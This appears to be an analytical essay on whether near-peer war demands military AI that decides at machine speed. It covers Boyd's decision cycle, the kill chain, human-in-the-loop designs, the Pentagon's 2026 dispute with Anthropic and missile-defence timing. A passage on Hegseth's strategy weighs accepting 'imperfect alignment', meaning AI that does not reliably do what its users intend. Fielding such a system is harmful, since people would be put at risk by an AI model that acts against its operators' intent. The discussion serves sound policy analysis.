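# Will near-peer war be too fast for human decisions? The evidence, and the case for faster military AI

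## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Many senior officers argue that a war between well-matched powers would be too fast and confusing for people to make every decision, and that armed forces therefore need artificial intelligence (AI). General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's highest-ranking officer, gave a short version of this argument in September 2026, when he told an air and space conference that the advantage in a future fight will go to the side that can see, understand, decide and act first (quoted in Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*).

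How much the US military leaves to software depends in part on whether its leaders accept this claim. In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. (The Trump administration renamed the Department of Defense the Department of War in 2025.) The policy in force at the time required reviews to ensure that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Two months earlier, the Pentagon had revised its doctrine for choosing targets. The new text states that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg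 that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

The question also matters for how the Pentagon is organised and how it spends money. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, has ordered preparations for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. He has also ordered preparations for a new buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Support for the command in Congress looked tenuous in early December 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

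### What "fast" and "chaotic" mean

Speed in war can mean the speed of an engagement, a campaign or the whole war. An engagement is one exchange of fire, such as a destroyer's defence against an incoming missile, and can be over in seconds or minutes. A campaign is a connected series of operations, such as landing an army on an island and keeping it supplied, and takes at least days and often months. The war runs from the first shots to the ceasefire and may last weeks or years.

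A long, slow war can include fast engagements and campaigns. At Midway in June 1942, American dive-bombers wrecked three Japanese aircraft carriers in about five minutes, after some three hours in the air, but the battle went on for days and the Pacific war for another three years. Germany's 1940 campaign defeated France in six weeks, but Germany was still fighting five years later.

Caine's remarks span these levels. According to OKDIARIO's *Dan Caine, jefe del Estado Mayor Conjunto de EEUU* (2026), a Spanish article that cites the official transcript, he said that commanders' decision time had shrunk from weeks to days to seconds. A decision that takes weeks is usually about where to send a force, and one that takes seconds is usually about whether to shoot. He may have meant that the same decisions now take less time, or that commanders now face many more of the very short ones, and each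 claim would need different evidence. Officials also expect both quick decisions and long wars. Military Times reports that Pentagon leaders want to decide faster than any enemy, and that defence leaders and strategists expect conflicts with peer adversaries to involve long operations and sustained mental strain.

"Chaotic" covers several problems. One is jamming, in which an opponent transmits noise on the frequencies that radios, drones and satellite navigation use, so the links fail. Another is the loss of satellites, which carry messages, take pictures and give units their location. China and Russia have destroyed defunct satellites with missiles, according to Space.com's *The battlefield now extends all the way to the moon*. A third is too much data. Military Times describes small-unit leaders in Ukraine who had plenty of information but little certainty, and made serious decisions with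 limited guidance from above. Finally, commanders scatter their units so that one missile cannot destroy many of them, which leaves a larger number of junior leaders on their own when radios fail.

Speed and chaos can each lead to automation, but for different reasons. A ship's crew under missile attack may have no time to respond, even with excellent communications. In Caine's example from Ukraine, as Harper reports it, the problem is lost communications. Small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera now sometimes use computer vision to keep flying at a target after jamming has cut the link. Software does the last part of the pilot's job because the pilot can no longer reach the drone, and it would be useful even if the drone flew slowly.

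### Deciding fast and adopting fast

Officials draw two conclusions from the claim. The first is that AI should act at machine speed, meaning a pace set by computers that is too fast for a person to approve each step. *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), a Small Wars Journal essay on war beyond 2030, makes the most extreme version of this argument. It argues that if AI becomes generally as capable as people, any military that keeps humans in charge of each action, or even supervising, will lose.

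The other conclusion concerns adoption speed, or how quickly an armed force develops, buys and fields AI. Britain's military chief stated this conclusion by itself in the *Chief of Defence Staff speech at London Tech Week*, saying that the side that adopts technology faster than its opponent will win. The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January treats military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Hegseth, who signed the strategy, wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also tells his staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its developers and users intend.

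A force can have either of these two kinds of speed without the other, though they are easy to confuse. In a single sentence of the strategy, Hegseth orders officials to measure both "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time". The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which can detect and fire at incoming missiles by itself, entered service in 1980, so an ordinary, slow procurement system produced machine speed in a narrow task more than four decades ago. Conversely, a memorandum that Hegseth signed in September 2026 would get counter-drone equipment to soldiers sooner without making them quicker to fire it. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memorandum aims to cut approval times for tested systems to days or weeks, and it leaves the existing rules on their operational use unchanged.

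### Near-peer war, tempo and the decision cycle

Near-peer war is war between states whose forces are roughly comparable, such as the United States and China. American officers usually explain it by contrasting it with the wars of the past 25 years. MeriTalk's *Caine Urges Joint Force to Adapt Now for Contested, Technology-Driven War* reports Caine's view that those were largely counterinsurgency wars, in which US forces had decisive advantages in airpower, the electromagnetic spectrum, logistics and troop protection. In Afghanistan, an American patrol could assume that any aircraft overhead was friendly and that its radio would work, but it could assume neither in a war against China. Caine did not name China in his speech, though Military Times reports that much of the Pentagon's interest in deciding faster comes from worry about a conflict with China and from the lessons of Ukraine.

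Tempo is the rate at which a force completes actions relative to its opponent, so a slow force can still have the higher tempo. For example, a brigade that needs twelve hours to prepare an attack has the higher tempo if its opponent needs a full day to move reserves into the way. In the U.S. Air Force's *Wilsbach outlines strategy for confronting adversaries, Air Force success* (2026), General Ken Wilsbach, the service's chief of staff, describes a contest of tempo when he says that adversaries believe they can make American forces react by moving faster than those forces can respond.

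The usual model of how a force gains tempo is the decision cycle, or OODA loop, which the American fighter pilot and strategist John Boyd developed in the 1970s and 1980s. A person or a staff observes what is happening, orients (fits the new information into an understanding of the situation), decides, acts, and then observes the result. In the popular reading of Boyd, whoever completes the cycle sooner changes the situation before the opponent has made sense of it.

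### The kill chain, step by step

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The US Air Force divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose an army wants to destroy a truck-mounted missile launcher near a coast.

A radar satellite picks up an object of about the right size on a coastal road (find). A drone flies over for a closer look, and an analyst identifies the launcher and works out its exact position (fix). The launcher drives off, and the drone follows it (track). Staff officers then choose a weapon, look for civilians and friendly troops nearby, check the strike against the law and the rules of engagement, and ask a commander for approval (target). An aircraft releases a missile (engage). Analysts then study new pictures to see whether the launcher was destroyed, and if it wasn't, the process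 starts again (assess).

The commander's decision to strike takes up only part of one step in the kill chain. Much of the remaining time is spent moving information between people or waiting for a drone or an aircraft to arrive. MeriTalk's *Former NSA Director* (2026) retells an example from Iraq given by Keith Alexander, a former director of the US National Security Agency. Intercepted intelligence was taking 16 hours to reach the people who needed it to locate targets, and operators and engineers redesigned the process so that it took about a minute. They saved those hours without having to remove anyone from the decision. Shortening the kill chain and removing people from it are therefore separate goals, although AI can serve both.

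The kill chain is also narrower than the decision cycle. A general deciding whether to give up a town goes through all of Boyd's stages without striking anything.

### What the person does and what the software does

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. Some equipment, such as the Patriot air-defence battery, allows both. Its crew can require an operator to authorise each launch, or use an automatic mode in which the battery launches unless an operator stops it. In automatic mode, the operator can prevent a mistaken launch only if there is time to notice the mistake and react. The revised American targeting doctrine, in passages quoted by NDTV, describes a similar change, from systems "in which a human initiates actions" to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

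A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or plans to a person who decides. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The Maven Smart System, which US forces used in the 2026 war with Iran, is a decision-support system. It gathers intelligence and proposes targets, and officers choose among them. Israel's Harpy drone, which circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives into it, is an autonomous weapon by most definitions. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes on the military news site Task & Purpose between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it.

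The line is harder to draw in practice. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* classifies weapons by who selects the target, so a Ukrainian drone that flies itself the last few hundred metres to a vehicle its pilot picked out would count as semi-autonomous. If the same drone chose among several vehicles after losing its link, it would count as autonomous. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The limits of decision support are also unclear because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An officer who glances at each target on a list and approves them all is formally in the loop, but the software does most of the choosing.

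### Escalation and crisis stability

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. It is often deliberate, as when a government bombs a capital to frighten its opponent into giving way. Inadvertent escalation follows from a deliberate act whose effect on the opponent nobody foresaw. An air force might destroy a radar to clear a path for its bombers, without knowing that the opponent also relied on that radar for warning of nuclear attack. Accidental escalation comes from an error or an unauthorised act, as when a missile crew mistakes an airliner for a bomber and shoots it down. Automation could contribute to both inadvertent and accidental escalation, but the remedies differ. Better testing might prevent the mistaken launch, but it would not prevent the radar strike, because the weapons used in that strike worked as intended.

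Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. It overlaps with second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, and people often treat the two as the same. Missile submarines that an enemy cannot find give a country a second-strike capability, which removes most of the reason to attack it first with nuclear weapons. But if the same country keeps its fighter aircraft in the open on a few airfields within range of enemy missiles, whichever side fires first could destroy much of the other's air force on the ground. A crisis could then be unstable at the conventional level even if every submarine is safe.

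### Which evidence bears on which question

The time available in an engagement can be calculated from missile speeds and detection ranges, but these figures are almost useless for estimating how long a campaign or war will last. Recent wars are the best evidence for that, though hardly any were between near-peers. Wargames about the United States and China involve the right opponents, but their designers often fix the turn length and starting conditions in advance, so a game may be fast only because of those assumptions.

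Timed exercises in which staffs do the same planning or targeting task with and without AI can show how many minutes the software saves and whether the plans are as good, but not whether the saved time would have changed a battle.

The evidence on escalation is more indirect. Theory can identify how automation might raise or lower the risk, but not how large each effect is. Accidents and near misses show how crews and automated systems fail together in real operations, where people are afraid, but governments keep many such cases secret and nobody counts the times when nothing went wrong. In experiments and games with human players, researchers can vary one thing, such as whether an AI or a person controls a weapon, and compare what the players do, with nobody's life at risk. Simulated crises played by language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are easy to repeat hundreds of times.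 They test how those models choose, which matters if military staffs start asking them for advice, but they are much weaker evidence of how a government would choose.

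## The argument for deciding at machine speed

The argument began with John Boyd's attempt to explain why American F-86 pilots did so well in the Korean War against Soviet-built MiG-15s, which could climb faster and fly higher. Part of his answer was that the F-86 gave its pilot a better view and responded faster to the controls, so the pilot could switch manoeuvres while his opponent was still reacting to the last one. In *Patterns of Conflict*, a briefing he gave and revised for about a decade from the mid-1970s, Boyd extended the idea to armies. He argued that a force with the faster decision cycle could make the opponent's command collapse.

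Boyd was thinking of people on both sides, but Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defence from 2014 to 2017, applied his idea to computers. In a November 2015 speech, Work listed attacks that defenders would immediately need a machine's help to counter, including cyberattacks, jamming and missiles arriving at six times the speed of sound. The next year he said that the United States would delegate decisions to machines only where events moved faster than people could react, and he expressed concern that a competitor might delegate more.

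John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of the AI company SparkCognition, named this kind of war in their 2017 article "On Hyperwar". In an interview C4ISRNET published that August, Husain said that AI would shrink the decision cycle "to nothingness", making it almost impossible to keep people in the loop in most places. He still expected people to choose whether to start a war and commanders to set its aims, and he thought an armed force could reduce safety by giving up human control too soon. His company sold AI, so he had a commercial interest in the forecast.

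Husain's *AI is Shaping the Future of War* (2021) treats a war as a huge number of small decision cycles inside larger ones. He suggests dividing the battlefield into cells and letting software compare the strength of the two sides in each one. The software would repeat the comparison as units move and send forces wherever they would have the largest advantage. No human staff could keep up with thousands of these comparisons. He argues that a small force of drones directed by such software could always outmanoeuvre a much larger conventional force.

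His evidence is much narrower than that conclusion. One of his examples is a 2020 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which an AI easily beat a human F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights. The software received its opponent's exact position at every moment, which no pilot can count on in a real war. The grid has the same weakness, because it works only if sensors correctly detect what is in each cell. Advocates of machine speed often predict a war full of jamming and deception, the conditions in which software is most likely to make fast but wrong decisions.

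Chinese military writers were making similar predictions at about the same time. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on China's military, described them in *Battlefield Singularity*, a 2017 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The title refers to the point when human minds can no longer keep up with the pace of combat. Chen Hanghui, a writer at a Chinese army command college, expected commanders to hand most decisions to machines when that point came. Chinese strategists call the wider change "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI shapes everything from intelligence to logistics, and China's 2019 defence white paper described it as on the horizon.

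The largest US programme built on the idea is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). It is meant to connect the sensors and weapons of every service, and of allies, so that a satellite's detection can quickly reach whichever ship or battery is best placed to fire. The Pentagon is spending billions of dollars on the AI, networks and autonomous systems involved, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon wants ‘decision advantage.’ Is that enough?* (2026). Much of this work would shorten the kill chain by moving information between people faster, as Keith Alexander's engineers did in Iraq. That work would be worth doing even if a person approved every shot.

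General Caine went further in April 2026, saying that autonomous weapons would be a "key and essential part of everything we do", as Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026) reports. His September speech summarizes the whole argument.

### The premises, and what would test them

Written out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Engagements outrun people. At least some attacks arrive before a person can understand them and respond. This is an empirical claim, and missile speeds, detection ranges and human reaction times can test it.
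2. The faster side wins. This is also empirical, but much harder to test, because the faster side in a real war is often also the richer or better trained one. Recent wars, wargames and timed exercises each offer part of an answer.
3. The opponent will automate. This is a forecast of what another government will choose to do. The evidence is what that government writes, buys and practises.
4. Human approval becomes a bottleneck. Exercises and experiments can test this by measuring how long people take over each decision and what they do when decisions pile up.
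5. Jamming cuts remote control. The war in Ukraine tests this every day.
6. Therefore, armed forces should delegate decisions to machines.

Besides the premises, the conclusion requires a judgement that the machine's mistakes would do less harm than human delay, and that no other remedy would work as well. Test data can inform that judgement, but someone has to decide how many wrongly destroyed vehicles are acceptable to save one ship.

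The premises also support different amounts of delegation. If engagements are too fast for people to respond, that alone justifies an automatic gun on a destroyer, whatever the opponent does. Letting software plan campaigns or choose targets deep in enemy territory is a much broader policy, and it depends on the claim that the faster side wins at those levels too.

### Ninety seconds, and the dispute with Anthropic

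American officials have cited the short time available for missile defence to argue that engagements move too fast for people to make the decisions, most prominently in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on a podcast that he had challenged the company with a scenario in which the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile.

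Michael argued that a human operator might be unable to tell by eye what to shoot at, according to WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026), an Associated Press story. He considered an automatic response low-risk because it would take place in space, against an object attacking the country. He also asked who could object to a laser that automatically shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers.

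The two sides disagree about how Anthropic answered. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a conversation in early December 2025 between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Michael. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei had suggested the Pentagon check with the company during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every version of the contract the company proposed would have allowed missile defence.

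Michael's own account supports Anthropic on the main point. He said the company offered exceptions for the hypersonic missile and for a drone swarm. He rejected this approach because he could not predict every way the military might use AI over the next 20 years, and the Pentagon then insisted on "all lawful use". The talks therefore failed over who sets the limits on all the other uses, not over the 90-second missile. Constantin (2026) draws the same conclusion in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*, from the emails between Michael and Amodei that a court released in the summer.

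Michael's missile scenario is a good argument for automatic fire at an unmistakable target when nobody has time to think. But the Phalanx gun already works that way without a language model, and the scenario doesn't show what Claude would add. It also gives no reason to automate decisions that take hours, such as whether to bomb a bridge.

### Does the faster side win?

Boyd's later version of the decision cycle was more complicated than the popular one, in which the faster side wins. In his last diagram of it, drawn in the mid-1990s, orientation is the largest part. Orientation includes a person's experience, culture and habits of analysis, and it affects both what they notice and what they do. Someone who has misunderstood the situation can go through the cycle very quickly and make things worse each time.

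James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear and AI strategy, builds on this in *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of Intelligent Machines*. He argues that machine learning cannot reliably replace people in understanding a strategic situation, because war keeps producing situations unlike those in the data it was trained on. He also thinks that limiting AI to tactical decisions would not contain the problem, since a small tactical act can have strategic effects. His objection is strongest for campaigns and weaker for a missile ten seconds from a ship, when understanding the enemy's politics wouldn't change what the crew should do.

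A similar objection comes from inside the US Army's own college. White, the deputy director of its Center for Strategic Leadership, argues in *Untying the OODA Loop* that AI is turning Boyd's loop into a straight line. (The essay appeared after September 2025, since it refers to the Department of War by its new name.) He describes the change in three stages:

- Software merges observing and orienting into one step. The F-35 fighter, for instance, combines data from its radar, cameras and radio links into a single picture on the pilot's visor.
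- Software then starts to forecast. Some programs use terrain and past movements to estimate where an enemy will set up defences days ahead.
- Finally the decision disappears as a separate step. The software attaches a confidence score to its prediction and acts once the score passes a threshold that somebody set earlier.

White's examples of the last stage include the Phalanx, the Aegis ship-defence system, Israel's Iron Dome and Ukrainian drones that steer themselves through the final part of an attack. White worries that a force built on prediction loses the ability a loop provides to notice and correct its mistakes. An enemy who works out what triggers the system can feed it false signals, and a system that has learned from past battles may fail to recognise a new tactic.

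White's main comparison is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped wipe roughly a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in one key futures market gave traders time to come back, and prices recovered most of the loss that afternoon. White wants similar circuit-breakers in military networks, with restraint as the default when the software is uncertain. But no one can impose a pause on both sides in a war the way a stock exchange can on all its traders.

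A reader who replied to White thought that he had conceded too much. The reader argued that combining sensor feeds into one picture improves observation but may bypass orientation. Experienced commanders notice when something that should be there is missing, and they imagine how a plan might fail, whereas the reader thought a confidence score mostly reflects the data and assumptions that went into the model months or years before the battle. The reader did not test these claims, but an exercise could leave out something an experienced officer would expect to see, then compare how often staffs notice with and without the software.

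Acting first can also be a mistake for a side that understands the situation. The value of a decision depends on its timing as well as its quality, and speed improves the timing only when earlier is better. In the spring of 1943 the Soviet command expected a German attack near Kursk and considered striking first, but chose to wait behind deep defences, let the German armour wear itself out, and then counter-attack. On a much smaller scale, an air-defence battery that fires at the first objects on its radar may use up its interceptors on decoys, when waiting a few more seconds for a better track would have left it missiles for the real attack.

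In their 2022 article *Prediction and Judgment*, Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argue that the difficulty with military AI lies in institutions. AI makes prediction easier, they write, but predictions are useful only with good data and clear judgement about what to do with them. A parts depot has years of records, and its staff agree that their job is to keep trucks running. A headquarters fighting a new opponent may lack good data, and its officers may disagree about what they are trying to achieve. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to make human judgement more important. They also expect enemies to attack the data and judgement behind military AI, and they doubt that AI will lead to quick robotic wars.

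John Spencer, a retired US Army officer, is also sceptical. He told Navy Times that cohesion within a unit matters most and that speed alone is not enough. His view draws on experience of combat, but much of America's combat experience in the past 25 years comes from wars in which a slow decision seldom led to the loss of a whole ship or air base.

These objections don't show that speed is unimportant. If two forces understand a situation equally well, the one that acts sooner usually has more options. Caine's phrasing is consistent with this, since he puts understanding before deciding. But delegating decisions to machines makes sense only if the time saved is worth more than whatever understanding is lost, and this trade-off probably differs between a destroyer's defences and a general's plan.

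### Will the opponent automate?

General Chance Saltzman, then head of the US Space Force, gave an official version of this premise in February 2026. He said China is expanding space-based networks designed to "find, fix, and target U.S. forces within seconds, anywhere in the world". He also mentioned the first 12 satellites of a Chinese constellation meant to process data and make decisions in orbit (*Remarks by CSO Gen. Chance Saltzman*, 2026).

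Finding, fixing and targeting are only part of the kill chain. After those few seconds, a missile still has to fly to its target, and a ship can use that time to manoeuvre, jam the missile's seeker or release decoys. Saltzman was also describing what the network is meant to do, and it may perform quite differently against forces that hide and jam.

The writings that Kania studied show that some Chinese officers expect to hand decisions to machines, but they are weaker evidence of Chinese practice. The Communist Party has always insisted on tight control of the armed forces, and the writings don't show that it would let officers do this. Kania thought that Party leaders might distrust a machine that acts without orders, or might trust it more than they trust junior officers.

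Each side's forecasts also influence the other's. Chinese strategists followed Work's programme closely, and American officials now quote Chinese plans as a reason to speed up. Some of the evidence that China will automate therefore reflects Chinese reactions to American speeches.

If China automates its targeting, the United States would not necessarily have to automate its own decisions in response. It could instead scatter its aircraft over more airfields, build shelters for them, or deploy cheap decoys that draw Chinese missiles away from real targets.

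### The bottleneck argument

In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, make the most detailed case that human approval would fail under pressure. The essay probably dates from 2024, since it discusses Lavender, the Israeli targeting software that journalists revealed in April of that year, and uses the Pentagon's old name.

The title comes from an episode of the 1950s comedy *I Love Lucy*. Lucy and a friend have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. They fall behind and hide chocolates in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor, pleased to see no unwrapped chocolates, orders the belt to go faster.

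Hill and Gerras use the story to criticise the human-machine team, the Pentagon's favourite answer to worries about military AI. Such teams are supposed to outperform people or machines alone because each is good at different decisions. Hill and Gerras grant that people have special strengths, but they doubt that anybody could use those strengths in a system that runs at machine speed.

In their account, more sensors, large numbers of autonomous vehicles and tightly linked networks produce more decisions, and harder ones, than before. Recommendations queue up for the people who must approve them. The situation changes while a recommendation waits, so the eventual approval may be for a strike that no longer makes sense. Other units have planned around that strike, so the delay affects them too.

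The officers in the queue can ask for help, but everyone else is overloaded too. They can give up, which military culture strongly discourages. Or they can improvise, and Hill and Gerras expect most of them to do so in one of the following ways:

- Bundling. An officer stops approving strikes one at a time and approves a package of forty. The headquarters can still report a human in the loop, but the software has in effect chosen the individual targets and the officer is only supervising.
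- Deferring to the machine. An officer accepts each recommendation with barely a look. Hill and Gerras quote a Lavender user who gave each target 20 seconds and felt he added nothing beyond a "stamp of approval".
- Altering the settings. An officer without permission to do so marks urgent decisions as routine, extends deadlines, cuts the information on the screen, or lets the software handle more cases by itself.

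Each of these improvisations clears the queue but makes the system less safe. Extending one deadline may upset the timing of an attack that depends on it, and a simplified display may omit a school beside a depot. Hill and Gerras borrow the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", in which small faults in a complex, tightly connected system combine in ways nobody planned for. Commanders also have trouble seeing the improvisations because the figures that reach them improve, and they may respond by increasing the pace of work.

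This argument is a problem for people who want a human to approve every strike, because they have to explain what would stop that human from approving whatever the machine recommends. It is also a problem for officials who promise that people and machines together will be both faster and wiser, since the person may simply sign off on the machine's judgement. Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons which decide without human intervention are probably inevitable, and that pairing humans with AI will almost certainly not work in high-intensity war.

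Their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. They ran no experiment, and Lavender is a case of people deferring to a machine under a heavy workload, in a war against a much weaker opponent. They also suggest that an AI designed to weigh risks to people might make more compassionate choices than a person using a decision aid. They cite research in which people who learned that an algorithm had selected job applicants judged those applicants as less human. This is a reason to worry about people who use decision aids, but it isn't evidence that an AI would choose better.

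The essay also doesn't distinguish between having too many decisions for the available officers and having too little time for each decision. Suppose an officer needs 20 seconds for each target and the software proposes five targets a minute. The officer can clear three, so the backlog grows by two a minute and reaches 120 after an hour. A second officer would solve this problem, because together they could clear six a minute. But if each decision must be made within ten seconds, adding officers won't help, because each decision still takes 20. Missile defence can have too little time for each decision, while approving lists of buildings to bomb is usually limited by the number of officers.

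Hill and Gerras also assume that nobody can slow the rate at which decisions arrive. That is true when the enemy controls it, as in a missile attack. When an army's own software generates the targets, its commanders set the pace, and they can ask for fewer and better recommendations. In a near-peer war, targets could move away in the meantime, so the bottleneck is more serious for mobile missile launchers than for bridges. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Whether an army should respond by removing the people or by slowing the software depends on whether the enemy or the army itself sets the pace.

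### Jamming and the junior commander

The premise about jamming has the strongest evidence, since some drones in Ukraine keep flying at a target after losing their link to the pilot. Russia and Ukraine also avoid radio jamming without automation, by flying drones controlled through a long fibre-optic cable that trails behind them. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but the pilot keeps control until impact.

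Mission command is a much older solution for when a headquarters loses contact with its troops. It grew out of the Prussian army and is now US Army doctrine. A commander explains the purpose and limits of an operation, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. A captain who knows that the purpose is to keep a road closed until morning can keep doing so after the radio fails, and can move to a better position without asking. Ukrainian small-unit leaders have had to work somewhat like this when Russian jamming cut them off.

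Caine seems to want both solutions. In the September speech he also said better networks and autonomy would not matter without trusted leaders who can work under pressure, according to Military Times' *US military must adapt as formations will be ‘hunted’ by autonomous systems* (2026). Jon Macaskill, a retired Navy SEAL commander, told Navy Times that the person on the ground who understands the terrain is worth more than any video feed. He worries that the armed forces are losing this kind of judgement as veterans of the last wars retire.

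Mission command delegates a decision to somebody who is there, so it suits an infantry company, a submarine or an isolated air base. It doesn't help a drone, which has no one aboard, and a lieutenant is no faster than a general when a missile is seconds away. It also has risks, since a junior officer without communications may not know that a ceasefire has begun. But it shows that when headquarters can't decide, people on the scene sometimes can, so the decision doesn't always have to go to a machine. Much of the chaos that officials expect in a near-peer war would fall on units with people in them, and those people could make many of the decisions if their commanders had trained and trusted them to.

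### What the January 2026 memorandum means by speed

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, a Department of War memorandum, is the most consequential official document to invoke speed, but its argument differs from the one above. It describes a race driven by the "accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in American companies, and does not forecast how fast battles will be.

The paragraph headed "Speed Wins" is about managing that race. Hegseth tells officials to treat "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". He doesn't define "cycle time", which could mean a unit's decision cycle or the time needed to produce a new version of some software. Elsewhere he calls for software updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", which extends Boyd's race from pilots to procurement.

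In the same paragraph, Hegseth ranks the risks of moving slowly above those of "imperfect alignment", and he doesn't define alignment either. The usual AI meaning fits the document, but Pentagon officials also use the word for agreement between offices, and that meaning would make his claim much less striking. He doesn't estimate either risk.

A forecast of fast battles only partly supports that sentence. It is a reason to start early, because a defence against fast missiles is useless if it arrives after the war. When a missile is certain to hit unless something stops it, even a mediocre automatic interceptor is better than none. Michael's example of a missile in space is close to this case.

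In most other cases, faster battles call for better alignment. Suppose that a targeting system wrongly identifies one object in every 1,000, and that officers with ten minutes to check catch nine out of ten of those mistakes. One object in 10,000 is then struck by mistake. If the battle leaves no time to check, the software must make a tenth as many mistakes to be equally safe. The more someone believes that people will have no time to intervene, the more testing they should want beforehand. Hegseth's memorandum instead lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and it creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law.

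The case for quick adoption is stronger if the war is long, because the side that learns and updates faster gains a little every month, whereas in a war that ends within days each side fights with what it has already fielded. Caine's example from Ukraine fits this pattern. He credited the effect of cheap drones to weapons that are "fielded fast, adapted quickly, and scaled across the battlefield", as MeriTalk quotes him, and the armies there have had years to adapt.

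The risks of quick adoption also vary greatly by job. Hegseth's seven priority projects include GenAI.mil, which gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models, and Agent Network, which is to develop AI agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". A clerk can check a chatbot's bad summary against the original document, but an officer cannot take back a missile that software has already launched. Yet the memorandum's sentence about imperfect alignment covers both uses.

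## How much time weapons leave for a decision

The premise that engagements are too fast for human decisions is easiest to check for a single incoming weapon. The time left for a person to decide is the time from when a sensor can first detect the weapon until it hits, minus the time the sensor needs to confirm and track it and the time an interceptor needs to reach it. The heights, speeds and delays below are illustrative round numbers unless a source is named.

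### A missile coming over the horizon

Many anti-ship cruise missiles fly a few metres above the waves, so the curve of the Earth hides them from a ship's radar until they are close. The radar can first detect such a missile at a distance in kilometres of about 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres. (The 4.12 comes from the Earth's radius, enlarged by a third because air normally bends radar beams slightly downwards.) If the radar is 20 metres above the water and the missile is at 5 metres, the distance is about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, takes about 92 seconds to cover that distance, and one flying at 1,000 metres per second takes about 28 seconds.

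The crew can't use all of that time. Suppose the radar takes 10 seconds to detect the missile and establish a track, and the ship defends itself with the Sea Sparrow, a short-range interceptor. According to the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001), the Sea Sparrow works best against targets 1.5 to 6.5 km away and takes 6 to 25 seconds to reach them.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
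|---|---|---|
| Time from horizon to impact | 92 s | 28 s |
| Left for a decision, intercepting at 6.5 km | about 35 s | none (the interceptor arrives 14 s late) |
| Left for a decision, intercepting at 1.5 km | about 71 s | about 10 s |

An interception at 1.5 km is the ship's last chance, because there is no time for a second shot if the first one misses. To have time for two shots at the slower missile, the crew must decide within about half a minute. With the faster missile, even an instant decision doesn't leave enough time for two.

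Real attacks fit these figures fairly well. In 1987 an Iraqi jet fired an Exocet missile at the frigate USS Stark from 22.5 nautical miles (about 42 km) away, two minutes before impact, according to a timeline on the naval history site Station HYPO. A lookout saw the launch but mistook it for a distant ship, so much of the time had passed before anyone in charge knew they had a decision to make. In January 2024 a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, came within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. American destroyers had intercepted earlier Houthi missiles at eight miles or more, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. At 300 metres per second, a missile covers eight miles in 43 seconds and one mile in about five.

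The Houthis also fired ballistic missiles, which fall steeply and much faster. Navy Times' *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* quotes Commander Jeremy Robertson of the destroyer USS Carney as saying these engagements took nine to 20 seconds "from start to finish". His sailors repeatedly managed to decide whether and how to respond in that time, so ten seconds can be enough for a trained crew whose equipment has already found the missile and prepared a response. But the Houthis had far fewer missiles than China, which could fire many at once.

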